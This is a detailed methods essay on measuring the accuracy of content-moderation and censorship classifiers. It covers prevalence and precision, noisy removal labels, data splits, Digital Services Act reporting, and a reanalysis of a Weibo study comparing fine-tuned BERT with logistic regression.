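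Rarity alone could cause a drop of this size, because average precision falls with prevalence even if the ROC curve doesn't change. Suppose a tenth of the posts in an academic dataset are hateful, and a detector with bell-curve scores like those of S has an average precision of 0.40 there. At a prevalence of 0.7 per cent, the same detector would have an average precision of about 0.06, even though the posts were no harder to judge. The real figures are averages over many detectors and datasets, so rarity may not explain the whole drop, but the drop alone isn't enough to conclude that random tweets are harder to judge.

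Offensive tweets that weren't hateful, such as ordinary insults, were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones and made up about a third of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample. Detectors also did better where academic datasets covered the groups that people actually attacked, with a correlation of 0.76 across the twelve samples. That correlation may partly reflect prevalence, since India had both the most hate and the highest average precision.

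Hate was rarer in Nigeria than in the United States (0.3 per cent of tweets against 0.5), yet the best detector's average precision was 0.31 in Nigeria and 0.12 in the United States. Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity detector, scored only 0.09 on the same Nigerian tweets. The better detector was trained on data labelled under a definition of hate that the HateDay guidelines partly follow, which probably helped it.

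Some of these differences are also very uncertain. The Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets, and the best average precision was 0.09. A detector that ranked three of those tweets at the very top and scattered the other 28 among the rest would have about the same average precision.

The study's results on human review allow a rough estimate of ROC-AUC. Moderators who read the 1 per cent of tweets with the highest scores would find 20 to 40 per cent of the hate in most languages and countries. If they read 10 per cent, they would usually find 70 to 90 per cent. Because nearly all tweets are harmless, the share that moderators read is close to the false positive rate, so these results are roughly points on ROC curves. If the scores of hateful and harmless tweets each follow a bell curve, these points imply ROC-AUCs of about 0.9.

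At a prevalence of 0.7 per cent, only about 14 to 28 per cent of the tweets in the 1 per cent pile would be hateful. Readers can't work this out from the ROC-AUC alone. They need the prevalence and at least one point on the ROC curve.

Easy posts raise ROC-AUC, so it isn't a pure measure of difficulty either. A random day of tweets probably contains more easy posts than a dataset collected by keyword.

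### Newspaper comments cut to equal halves

When researchers balance a dataset by randomly discarding posts the platform left up, the effect on precision is easier to undo. In *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments*, Krejca, Kietreiber and colleagues (2025) predicted which reader comments the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* had deleted. They used a public corpus with 62,320 deleted comments. They give 1,011,773 as the number of comments still online, but the corpus's home page, OFAI's *One Million Posts*, lists this as the total, which makes the prevalence of deleted comments 6.2 per cent. They selected all the deleted comments and an equal number of random others.

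The model with the best ROC-AUC, 0.809, was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a text word by word. Besides the comment, it used the article's title and topic and the share of the user's other comments that were still online. Its precision was 0.734 and its recall 0.692, which on a balanced test set implies a false positive rate of 0.251. The full corpus has 15.2 kept comments for each deleted one, so precision there would be

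$$\frac{0.692}{0.692 + 0.251\times 15.2} \approx 0.15$$

In a random 10,000 comments, the model would flag about 2,780, of which only 426 were deleted.

This conversion assumes that the threshold stays the same and that deleted comments made up exactly half of the test set. The model's reported accuracy of 0.733 fits a share of 48 per cent better, which would raise the converted precision to 0.17. Because the researchers discarded comments at random, the true and false positive rates should hold for the rest of the corpus, but they may not hold for the newspaper's comments today.

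The same conversion for four of the models changes their order:

| Model | ROC-AUC | F1, balanced | Precision at 6.2% | F1 at 6.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with title, topic and user history | 0.809 | 0.713 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| LSTM with title and a simpler user history | 0.802 | 0.725 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Logistic regression | 0.726 | 0.656 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5, asked how strong its prediction is | not given | 0.673 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

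On the balanced test set, the second LSTM has the highest F1, and GPT-3.5 beats logistic regression. At the original prevalence, both comparisons reverse because the second LSTM and GPT-3.5 flag more kept comments. ROC-AUC, which does not depend on prevalence, ranks the first LSTM above the second in both cases, so it was a better guide here than F1 on the balanced set. But it does not show that more than five out of six flags would be wrong.

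The first LSTM's macro-F1 would fall from 0.72 on the balanced set to 0.55 at the original prevalence. A higher threshold would recover part of the loss, raising macro-F1 to about 0.64 at best if the scores follow bell curves.

Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Content Moderation*, collected 1.8 million Reddit comments, of which moderators had removed about 1.8 per cent. They tested classifiers on the original data and on a version with nearly equal numbers of removed and kept comments. For English comments, a multilingual transformer had a ROC-AUC of 0.668 on the original data and 0.661 on the balanced data, while its macro-F1 rose from 0.496 to 0.600.

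A program that flags nothing would have scored 0.495 on the original data, so the first classifier flagged almost nothing. For the second test, the researchers balanced the training data too, which in effect lowered the threshold for flagging a post. If the second classifier classified 60 per cent of each class correctly, its macro-F1 on the original mixture would be about 0.40, so by this measure it would make worse decisions on the platform than the first, despite the apparent improvement.

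### What a removal label records

Converting precision to another prevalence corrects the proportions but assumes the labels are right. HateDay's annotators judged every tweet, whereas a removal label shows only that a person or program had taken a post down by the time a researcher checked.

*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019) describes how to label comments by whether moderators removed them. The researchers saved Reddit comments as users posted them and looked up each one again 24 hours later. When a moderator removes a comment, Reddit replaces its text with the word "removed", so the researchers could exclude comments that users had deleted themselves. On Weibo, Fu and colleagues could not fully separate removed posts from those that users had deleted.

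Some removals also have little to do with the text. Moderators told Chandrasekharan and Gilbert that removing a comment sometimes removes all its replies, so the two researchers discarded over a million such replies from an initial 4.6 million removed comments. A classifier trained on those replies could have learned to flag harmless text.

The timing of the check also affects which comments are labelled as removed. Ye and colleagues waited a week before checking whether a comment was still there. When they rechecked a separate set of 452,000 comments after more than two months, they found that the first check had caught 93 per cent of the removals, so the other 7 per cent would have counted as kept.

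Researchers can also check too early whether a post has been removed. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 Reddit communities that publish their moderation logs. About one in seven concerned a case where moderators had made opposite decisions. Bots took 44 per cent of all actions, and humans often reversed the bots' decisions. One bot removed a comment containing "entrenched" because "tren" was on a keyword list for a ban on transgender topics. A researcher who checks before a human restores such a comment will record it as a removal.

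Almost 40 per cent of the comments in these logs were there because moderators had put the whole conversation under review. The reason such a comment disappeared may not be clear from its text. The communities had chosen to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so these proportions may differ elsewhere on Reddit.

Labels also reflect the habits of each community's moderators. According to *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), 16 per cent of the communities studied had removed more than 90 per cent of comments that mentioned "mod". Of 60 classifiers trained on such decisions, 16 flagged all 50 artificial comments that used the word without criticising moderators. A classifier like this may predict removals very well by copying the habit. That would suit someone saving Weibo posts before censors delete them, but it is of little use to a platform looking for posts that break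 its written rules.

The *Der Standard* labels have a similar problem. *One Million Posts* (Schabus, Skowron and Trapp, 2017) explains that the newspaper used machine-learning tools as well as professional moderators, and blocked some comments before they appeared. A new classifier may therefore score higher by agreeing with an older one. Even the professionals often disagreed about what was wrong with a comment. When three of them labelled the same 1,000 comments for categories such as "off-topic" and "discriminating", their agreement was between 0.3 and 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

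### What missed violations do to the measures

Moderators can't read everything, so the kept posts include many that broke the rules. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, estimated how many rule-breaking comments stayed up in 97 large Reddit communities. They trained a classifier for each community on its moderators' decisions and selected comments that at least 80 of the 97 flagged. Crowd workers then judged a sample of these against eight norms that most communities share, such as those against personal attacks and bigotry.

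They estimate that moderators removed only 4.9 per cent of violations in 2016–17 and 10.5 per cent in December 2020. Violations made up about 6 per cent of the comments left up in the first period and 4 per cent in the second. Some communities deliberately allow vulgar or sexual comments, so not all of these were oversights.

Violations that moderators left up are labelled as kept. These labels are correct if the goal is to predict removals, but wrong if the goal is to find violations. In the second case, the effect on the classifier's scores depends on which violations moderators missed.

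Take the usual 10,000 posts, with 300 removed, and suppose that 582 of the 9,700 kept posts, or 6 per cent, are also violations. In one case, moderators missed violations at random, so S scores the missed ones as highly as the removed ones. In the other, they missed only subtle violations, which S can't tell from harmless posts. With S's threshold at 2.2, the results are:

| | Precision | Recall | ROC-AUC |
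|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at random: measured on removals | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Missed at random: true value for violations | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Subtle ones missed: measured on removals | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Subtle ones missed: true value for violations | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

In the random case, S finds 291 violations that moderators missed, and every one counts as a wrong flag under the labels. Measured precision is therefore far too low, while recall is correct because the removed posts are a fair sample of all violations. In the other case, precision is about right, but recall and ROC-AUC are far too high because the test leaves out the violations that S can't recognise.

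For random errors, the effect on ROC-AUC follows a simple formula, which *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) derives in a more general form. Let $a$ be the share of violations among removed posts and $b$ their share among kept posts. Then

$$\text{measured ROC-AUC} = \tfrac12 + (a-b)\left(\text{true ROC-AUC}-\tfrac12\right)$$

With $a=1$ and $b=0.06$, a true ROC-AUC of 0.94 would be measured as 0.91. If a tenth of the removals were also mistakes ($a=0.9$), it would be measured as 0.87. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) also warns that an ROC curve doesn't show true performance when unlabelled cases are treated as negatives.

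By this formula, as long as $a$ is greater than $b$, a classifier with a higher true ROC-AUC also has a higher measured ROC-AUC, so random label errors don't change the order of classifiers in a large enough test. Balanced accuracy has the same property. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) cites a proof by Menon and colleagues that, among measures built only from the two error rates, balanced error is the only one for which the best classifier on noisy labels is always the best on clean labels too. F1 has no such guarantee.

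Moderators probably don't miss violations at random. They often act on user reports and keyword filters, so they are more likely to catch a slur than a veiled threat. If the test labels come from their decisions, the threats they miss are labelled as acceptable, and a classifier that recognises only slurs can outrank one that recognises both, even on ROC-AUC. Annotators can check for this by labelling a random sample of the posts that moderators left up, especially ones that the competing classifiers score differently.

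### Random and time-ordered splits

Ye and colleagues split their English comments at random into 90 per cent for training, 5 per cent for validation and 5 per cent for testing. With a random split, a test comment can come from the same thread or spam campaign as training comments, and some training comments may be newer than the test comment. A classifier on a live platform can learn only from older posts. A time-ordered split imitates this by training on posts up to a certain date and testing on later ones.

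Choosing between a random split and a split by date can change which classifier scores higher. Classifier K behaves a little like a filter that recognises texts moderators have already removed. A random split puts copies of the same text in both the training and test data, and K finds 45 per cent of the removed posts. Suppose K finds only 25 per cent of the removed posts from the following month, because spammers have changed their wording, while classifier S does as well as before. K's macro-F1 then drops from 0.77 to 0.67, below S's 0.75.

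A feature can also use information from the future. In the *Der Standard* study, the user-history feature counted a user's comments in the training data, and in one version also those discarded during balancing. Krejca and colleagues excluded test comments from this count, but their formula has no date limit, so it can include comments the user wrote after the one being tested. A simpler LSTM with the title and topic but no user history had a ROC-AUC of 0.777, compared with 0.809 for the best model. Some of that gain might disappear on a live forum, where the later comments don't exist yet.

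Rules change over time too. Ye and colleagues recorded one community replacing a ban on "politicians" and "CEOs" with a longer list that included employers, landlords and police. Over seven and a half months, moderators edited fewer than 1 per cent of rules in a typical week, and many edits changed only punctuation or capitals. A three-week dataset contains few such changes, but more will probably occur if a classifier runs for a year.

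Park and colleagues checked whether their classifiers from 2016–17 still worked on comments from 2020. Among 400 newer comments that fewer than 80 classifiers had flagged, 1.25 per cent were violations, compared with 1 per cent in the earlier period. The classifiers hadn't become noticeably worse at catching violations, at least when 97 of them voted and the cutoff was low. The check doesn't show whether any single classifier still ranked comments as well as before.

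If results are worse on later posts, comparing precision with ROC-AUC can help show why. If removals have only become rarer, precision at a fixed threshold falls but ROC-AUC stays the same, because it does not depend on prevalence. ROC-AUC will often fall too if the posts or rules have changed, although an influx of easily classified posts can hide a real decline.

### Accuracy figures under the Digital Services Act

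The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms must report at least once a year, and the largest ones every six months.

The Digital Services Act doesn't say which measure to use, who decides whether a post broke the rules, or which posts to test. Wei, Zufall and Jia, in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, argue that a platform could therefore choose whatever makes it look best. They built a keyword filter for a set of 1.7 million news comments, 5.9 per cent of them toxic. A program that flags nothing would have been 94 per cent accurate on this set. The filter was nearly 95 per cent accurate but found only 33 per cent of the toxic comments.

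They propose reading "accuracy" as precision and recall. Low precision means the system removes lawful speech, which interferes with freedom of expression. Low recall means it leaves discriminatory posts up, which concerns the right to non-discrimination. A single summary such as F1 would hide whether a platform removes too much or too little. ROC-AUC would be even less suitable, since the law concerns the errors a system actually makes, and those depend on its threshold.

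Precision is fairly easy to measure, because annotators only need to check a random sample of removals. Measuring recall requires estimating how many violations are still visible, and these are rare. To estimate a prevalence of 0.7 per cent to within a fifth of its value with 95 per cent confidence, annotators would have to read about 13,600 random posts.

Wei and colleagues reduce this work with stratified sampling. A classifier scores the visible posts and sorts them into groups by score. Annotators label a random sample from each group, and the estimate weights each group by its size. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people decide which posts are violations. In simulations, the best version needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling.

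They then tried it on personal attacks in six Reddit communities. In r/politics, 7 per cent of visible comments were personal attacks, and moderation had caught at most 10 per cent of all attacks. In r/legaladvice, the figures were 1.5 per cent and at most 84 per cent. The shares caught are upper limits because the researchers had to count every removed comment as an attack. This especially inflates the figure for r/legaladvice, where moderators remove many comments for being off topic. The shares caught also combine removals by humans and bots, while the Act calls for figures on automated systems alone.

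The choice of test posts can change the result as much as the choice of measure. A platform could evaluate its system on all visible posts or only on those that users have reported. Violations are probably much more common among reported posts, so the same system would have higher precision on them. Recall could differ too, because violations that nobody reports would not be counted.

Most platforms' voluntary reports have helped little with this. Wei and colleagues knew of only three companies, Facebook, YouTube and Snap, that published the prevalence of violations. Anyone can estimate recall from that figure, the total number of posts, the number of removals and the precision of those removals, by dividing the correct removals by the sum of correct removals and violations still visible.

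## What comparisons of logistic regression with fine-tuned transformers establish

A fine-tuned transformer may outscore a logistic regression on the same posts for reasons other than the model, because each score also depends on the labels, the split, the inputs and the threshold. The Weibo comparison by Ze and colleagues is a useful test case because its two measures disagree and its published numbers rule out some of the possible reasons.

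### The Weibo comparison

Ze and colleagues sampled 274,356 posts from Weiboscope's 2012 files and marked 9,755 of them (3.6 per cent) as censored. They randomly assigned 60 per cent of the posts to training and 20 per cent each to validation and testing. Chinese has no spaces between words, so they used a program called Jieba to divide the text into words.

For each word, they then calculated how often it appeared in censored posts as a share of all its appearances. Four logistic regressions used these word probabilities in different ways:

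- "Single most probable word" used only the highest probability in the post.
- "Multinomial probabilities" used the eight highest.
- "Vector length" treated the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of a post's words as a vector and used its length, $\sqrt{p_1^2+\dots+p_n^2}$.
- "Cosine similarity" used the cosine of the angle between that vector and a vector of ones.

Two transformers read the text itself. One was a small network with a single transformer block, which Ze and colleagues trained from scratch. The other was a Chinese BERT, which they fine-tuned by going through the training posts three times. They report these scores on the validation posts:

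| Model | ROC-AUC | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.941 | 0.733 |
| Transformer from scratch | 0.893 | 0.754 |
| Vector length | 0.823 | 0.586 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.806 | 0.744 |
| Multinomial probabilities | 0.781 | 0.596 |
| Single most probable word | 0.773 | 0.567 |

Ze and colleagues conclude that BERT performed best, which is true only by ROC-AUC. Macro-F1 and ROC-AUC disagree about which model is better in four of the fifteen pairs. Logistic regression on cosine similarity alone scores 0.011 higher than BERT on macro-F1 but 0.135 lower on ROC-AUC. Compared with logistic regression on vector length alone, it scores 0.158 higher on macro-F1 but 0.017 lower on ROC-AUC, so the measures can disagree even when neither model is a transformer.

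Most researchers use "logistic regression on text" to mean a model that gives every word in the vocabulary its own weight, often tens of thousands in total. The four regressions here instead used either one or eight numbers to summarize each post, so they could only learn how much weight to give those numbers.

### What the scores imply

More follows from the published scores than Ze and colleagues report. The F1 of the censored class is roughly twice the macro-F1 minus 0.98. It is also possible to calculate the highest macro-F1 that each ROC-AUC would allow if the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, as classifier S's do:

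| Model | ROC-AUC | Reported macro-F1 | Estimated F1, censored | Best macro-F1 with bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single most probable word | 0.773 | 0.567 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Multinomial probabilities | 0.781 | 0.596 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Vector length | 0.823 | 0.586 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.806 | 0.744 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Transformer from scratch | 0.893 | 0.754 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.941 | 0.733 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

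If the cosine model's scores followed bell curves, no threshold would give it a macro-F1 of 0.744, and even the other formula for macro-F1, the F1 of averages, would stay below 0.67. If both published numbers are right, the model's ROC curve must rise much more steeply at the left than it would with bell-curve scores, as classifier K's does. For example, a classifier would match both numbers if it put about 64 per cent of the censored posts and 3 per cent of the kept ones in a top group and ranked posts at random within each group.

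BERT's reported macro-F1 of 0.733, by contrast, is lower than its ROC-AUC would allow. With that ROC-AUC it could reach 0.76, higher than any macro-F1 in the table. Flagging too few posts (about 1.8 per cent) or too many (about 6.2 per cent) would give the reported score, so BERT might have ranked first on both measures with a better threshold.

Ze and colleagues don't say how they set the thresholds. They mention class weights only for the transformers and don't explain why the regressions had none. If the weights had shifted BERT's scores as the formula for inverse-frequency weights predicts, a threshold of 0.5 would have given a macro-F1 of about 0.62. Without weights, the same threshold would have given 0.73, almost exactly the reported value. BERT may have fitted its training posts so closely that the weights hardly affected its scores, but a different threshold could also produce the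 reported macro-F1.

Ze and colleagues suspect that F1 reached a ceiling because censorship also depends on factors outside the text, such as when and where a post was made. Missing this information may well limit every model, but it doesn't explain why BERT has a lower F1 than a logistic regression that ranks posts much worse, since it would hurt BERT's ranking too.

### Why the cosine model is hard to explain

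The cosine feature is an odd one to do so well. It equals

$$\frac{p_1+\dots+p_n}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{p_1^2+\dots+p_n^2}}$$

Doubling all the probabilities leaves the cosine unchanged, so it measures how even they are, not how high. Ze and colleagues illustrate their features with two invented four-word posts, one with word probabilities of 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the other with 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their cosines of 0.66 and 0.99 seem sensible, but a harmless post of four words, each with a probability of 0.03, has a cosine of exactly 1. Perhaps the code differed from the description, or perhaps evenness happens to be informative on Weibo.

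Information about the validation labels may also have leaked into the model. Ze and colleagues write that they applied their feature methods to the training data, but it isn't clear whether they counted words only in training posts. If they counted words in all the posts, a word that occurs in only one post would have a probability of 1 if that post was censored and 0 if it wasn't. No kept post could contain a word with a probability of 1, so the single-word model would find many censored validation posts almost without error. But it has the lowest macro-F1 of the six, so this kind of leakage is unlikely, at least for that model.

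A milder fault would better explain its poor result. If the same training posts supplied both the word probabilities and the examples for the regression, the regression would give heavy weight to words with a probability of 1. Many of these would be rare words that happened to occur in one censored post, so they would be poor evidence that a new post was censored. The published list of the twenty words most likely to be censored is consistent with this explanation. All twenty have a probability of 1.0, and they include "churn rate" and "reputation" as well as "Hongkong Revolution".

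Repeated texts, which a random split can put in both the training and validation sets, could explain the steep curves. "Repost" is among the most common words in the censored posts, and a model could recognise a repost without learning anything general about censorship. This could also explain how the transformer trained from scratch, which doesn't use the word probabilities, got 0.754 when bell curves would give at most 0.69. Removing near-copies from the validation set would test this explanation.

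### Labels and the earlier record

Ze and colleagues write that a post counts as censored if Weiboscope recorded "permission denied" for it. This is hard to accept because, by the University of Hong Kong's counts, only about one post in 2,600 has that label. A random sample of 274,356 posts should contain about a hundred of them, but the study has 9,755, more than a tenth of all such posts in the collection.

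Either the sample wasn't random or the label also covers posts that users deleted themselves. Deleted posts of every kind make up 4.8 per cent of the collection, which is much closer to the study's 3.6 per cent. If Ze and colleagues used that wider label, their classifiers were partly predicting which posts users would choose to delete.

They also write that the cosine model surpasses an earlier score of 0.634. Ahmed and Kumar (2021) obtained that score in *Classification of Censored Tweets in Chinese Language using XLNet* by fine-tuning a transformer called XLNet on 1,512 posts from late 2018. About half of their posts were censored, and their validation set had only 189 posts. Ahmed and Kumar report 0.634 for precision, recall and F1, which suggests micro-averaging. If so, the score is accuracy, and 120 correct answers out of 189 would produce it. On the 2012 sample, a program that flags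 nothing has an accuracy of 0.964. The two scores measure different things on different posts, so neither surpasses the other.

### How much could be chance

The validation set has about 54,900 posts, but only about 1,950 are censored, and they account for most of the uncertainty. If $F$ is the F1 of the censored class and $D$ is the number of flagged posts plus the number of censored posts, its standard error is approximately

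$$\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)(2-F)}{D}}$$

This treats the posts as independent and the trained model as fixed. For the cosine model, $F$ is about 0.51. If it flagged about as many posts as were censored, $D$ is about 3,900 and the standard error of $F$ is 0.010. The F1 of the kept class hardly varies, so the standard error of macro-F1 is about half as large, 0.005. BERT's standard error is similar.

If the two models' errors were unrelated, the difference between their macro-F1s would have a standard error of about 0.007, and the 95 per cent interval around the observed difference of 0.011 would run from about −0.003 to 0.025. But both models scored the same posts and probably often misclassify the same ones, so the standard error is probably smaller. If the correlation between the two scores' sampling errors is above about one third, the interval excludes zero.

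A paired bootstrap, which requires only each model's decisions on the same posts, would settle this part of the question. The researcher draws posts from the validation set at random, with replacement, to build a new set of the same size, then computes both models' macro-F1 on it and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the differences form the confidence interval.

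The DeLong test is the usual choice for comparing ROC-AUCs. For each censored post, it calculates the share of kept posts with lower scores, and for each kept post, the share of censored posts with higher scores. The average of either set of shares is the ROC-AUC. The variation in the shares gives its standard error, and combining that variation with the covariance between two models' shares gives the standard error of the difference. If the scores followed bell curves, the standard errors here would be about 0.003 for BERT and 0.005 for the cosine model. BERT's lead of 0.135 is more than twenty times the standard error of the difference, so random variation in which posts were chosen for validation can't explain it.

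The other reversal is easier to believe on both measures. Cosine similarity scores 0.158 higher than vector length on macro-F1, far more than sampling error would explain. Its ROC-AUC is 0.017 lower, a gap of about two and a half standard errors even without accounting for the pairing.

Neither test accounts for variation between training runs. Logistic regression gives essentially the same result each time it is trained on the same data, but fine-tuned BERT's results vary because the new final layer starts with random weights and the posts are presented in random order. In the experiments on abusive language by Zhang, Hangya and Fraser, many macro-F1 results varied by a point or more between runs. If BERT's macro-F1 on Weibo has a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, the standard error of the difference rises from 0.007 to 0.012, which is larger than the difference itself. One run of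 BERT therefore can't show that the cosine model has the higher macro-F1.

Posts also come in clusters, because a user whom the censors watch may have many posts removed, and reposts of the same text tend to be removed or left up together. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) simulated test data with 50 to 200 clusters of 100 to 300 observations each. When observations within a cluster were strongly correlated, ordinary 95 per cent intervals for a three-class macro-F1 contained the true value only 36 to 44 per cent of the time, compared with 91 to 95 per cent for intervals that treated each cluster as a unit.

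The Weibo data are probably less extreme. The full collection has 14.4 million users, so a small random sample would include few posts from most of them. Copied texts may be the bigger problem. A bootstrap can account for repeated users by drawing whole users instead of single posts, or for copied texts by drawing whole groups of copies.

A validation set would need about 6,000 censored posts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.011 in macro-F1 at the 5 per cent level, if the two models' errors were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, it would need about 3,000. Clustering would raise both numbers.

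### Comparisons with closer controls

Other researchers have compared word-based linear models with transformers more carefully, though mostly on labels other than removals. An early paper, *Comparing BERT against traditional machine learning text classification* (González-Carvajal and Garrido-Merchán, 2020), reports tests of BERT on four tasks against models that used TF-IDF, a word count that gives more weight to words found in few documents. BERT was more accurate on all four. On film reviews, its accuracy was 0.939, compared with 0.895 for logistic regression.

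The largest gap was on Chinese hotel reviews, where the transformer scored 0.938 and the best word-based model scored 0.740. But González-Carvajal and Garrido-Merchán don't mention dividing the Chinese text into words first, and their TF-IDF software doesn't do this by default. The word-based model may therefore have treated whole phrases as single words. If so, much of the gap came from how its input was split.

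Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Classifier*, show how much the threshold can matter. They used six collections of legal texts and compared BERT with linear support vector machines, which, like logistic regression, add up weighted word features. For one version of the linear model, they tuned a threshold for each label by cross-validation. The macro-F1 scores, here averages over many labels and in per cent, were:

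| Dataset | Linear, default | Linear, tuned thresholds | BERT, their own run | BERT, published earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR (A) | 53.1 | 64.9 | 55.6 | 63.6 |
| ECtHR (B) | 63.9 | 68.7 | 60.5 | 73.4 |
| SCOTUS | 68.9 | 71.5 | 55.9 | 58.3 |
| EUR-LEX | 55.4 | 62.7 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| LEDGAR | 80.0 | 79.9 | 80.7 | 81.8 |
| UNFAIR-ToS | 75.1 | 79.9 | 80.3 | 81.3 |

The linear model beats the published BERT on one of six datasets with default thresholds and on three with tuned thresholds. BERT didn't get the same tuning, so the second comparison may favor the linear model as much as the first favored BERT.

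BERT's results also depended on how Lin and colleagues ran it. By default, it reads only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The earlier researchers had split long documents into segments and combined the results, which accounts for much of their higher BERT scores on the two human rights datasets, ECtHR (A) and (B). Weibo posts are too short for this to matter. Lin and colleagues also suggest that linear models did well because the documents were long enough for word counts to be informative, which may not be true of short posts.

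A more recent comparison tuned thresholds for both kinds of model. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, fine-tuned HerBERT, a Polish version of BERT, to detect five categories of harmful text. They also trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, made from words, word pairs and short strings of letters. They scored both by macro-F1 over the five categories:

| Model | Validation data | Outside data |
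|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.868 | 0.462 |
| HerBERT | 0.911 | 0.496 |

The outside data are 520 harmful requests to chatbots, written in a different style from most of the training texts. HerBERT leads by only 0.043 and 0.034 on the two sets. Górski and colleagues conclude that recognising words is enough for most of the task on familiar data.

These gaps are uncertain because the thresholds didn't all come from the same data, and only four of the 520 requests count as vulgar, although vulgarity determines a fifth of the score. With another set of thresholds, HerBERT scored 0.699 on 348 of the requests, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.493 to 0.797. Those thresholds made it flag every harmless text as criminal. The outside data contain almost no harmless text, so testing on them couldn't reveal this error. Changing HerBERT's thresholds changed the score about six times as much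 as switching to logistic regression did.

Górski and colleagues also found that their main result depended on how thresholds were set. HerBERT, with tuned thresholds, first appeared to beat another transformer, Sójka, by 0.699 to 0.619, but Sójka was using its default threshold. When both had thresholds tuned on the same calibration data, Sójka led by 0.782 to 0.712. A paired bootstrap gave an interval of −0.263 to 0.046 for HerBERT's score minus Sójka's.

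The result also depends on which transformer is fine-tuned. When Górski and colleagues chose their base model, they trained three candidates with identical settings. Even with thresholds tuned on the test data, the macro-F1s on the outside requests were 0.601 for HerBERT, 0.282 for a Polish RoBERTa and 0.158 for a multilingual one. The logistic regression scored 0.462, so someone who had tried only one transformer could have found it better or worse than logistic regression. The comparison is rough because these were early runs on an older set of training texts.

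A comparison can also look precise without making clear what its scores measure. *CoGate-LSTM* (Mohammad, 2025) tests a new model on Wikipedia comments that annotators had marked for six kinds of toxicity. It reports macro-F1 scores for two of its baselines, 0.812 for fine-tuned BERT and 0.789 for logistic regression, with 95 per cent intervals that don't overlap. But the six F1 scores reported for each model average 0.64 for BERT and 0.47 for logistic regression. In an appendix, Mohammad recalculates logistic regression's macro-F1 from its errors on toxic and non-toxic comments and gets 0.841, higher than BERT's 0.812.

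These numbers probably mix macro-F1 over six labels with macro-F1 over two classes, so BERT could be far ahead of logistic regression, slightly ahead, or behind. In the table of F1 scores by label, BERT's advantage is greatest on rare labels such as threats, where it scores 0.51 and logistic regression scores 0.08. This pattern is plausible, but given the other inconsistencies, it needs confirming elsewhere.

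### Comparisons on moderators' decisions

Few comparisons use moderators' actual decisions. Krejca and colleagues trained a logistic regression on *Der Standard*'s deletions, but they did not fine-tune a transformer and relied on published results for BERT. Their logistic regression used only the words of a comment, while their best LSTM also used the comment's context, so the LSTM's higher ROC-AUC cannot be attributed to the model alone.

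Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues (2021), in *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd*, come closer to the comparison needed. They published comments from the German newspaper *Rheinische Post* with its professional moderators' decisions, and tested fine-tuned transformers against simpler algorithms, including logistic regression. Crowd workers labelled the same comments, so researchers can check whether a transformer's advantage at predicting removals also holds for predicting what readers consider abusive.

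However, the crowd's labels are very noisy. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) describes the dataset as 85,000 comments, each labeled by five annotators, whose agreement was only 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random label errors shrink the differences in ROC-AUC between models, so when the gap measured on these labels is small, the real gap may be larger.

Górski and colleagues tested three transformers of about the same size on 23,539 posts from the Polish site Wykop.pl, some of which moderators had banned. None had logistic regression as a rival, but the results show how much can vary when the architecture hardly does:

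| Model | F1, banned posts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained by Górski and colleagues | 0.667 | 0.855 |
| Sójka | 0.754 | 0.230 |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 0.762 | 0.354 |

The first and third models both start from HerBERT. Górski and colleagues had trained theirs to detect harmful language, and many posts that Wykop's moderators allow are full of insults. The published rates imply that about half of the posts were banned, so flagging every post would also give an F1 of about 0.67. The training task made more difference here than any gap between HerBERT and logistic regression in the validation results.

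### What it would take to credit the architecture

The Weibo results show only that, on these validation posts and with these labels, the fine-tuned BERT ranked posts better than a regression on one summary number. They don't show that logistic regression makes better decisions than BERT, because the difference in macro-F1 is small, BERT ran once, and it is unknown how the thresholds compared. They also don't show that transformers rank censored posts better than an ordinary logistic regression on words, because Ze and colleagues didn't train such a regression.

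A fair test would start with that missing model. Both models would read the same text and learn from the same training posts, with the same class weights or none. Any word statistics would come only from the training posts, ideally with each post left out of the statistics used for its own features. Copies of a text would all go in either the training set or the test set, and test posts would be newer than training posts. The data behind *No Time Like the Present* (2022) would suit this test well because they include every comment that readers submitted to a large German newspaper, including those never published, with the date and the moderators' decision.

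The models would also need comparable tuning. If a researcher tries twenty settings for BERT and one for logistic regression, the difference in scores partly reflects the extra tuning. Researchers would also need to choose every threshold by the same rule on validation posts, then use the test set once. Reporting macro-F1 at both the default and the tuned threshold would show how much of a gap comes from the choice of threshold. Several runs of BERT and a paired bootstrap over users or groups of copied posts would show how much of the gap could be due to chance.

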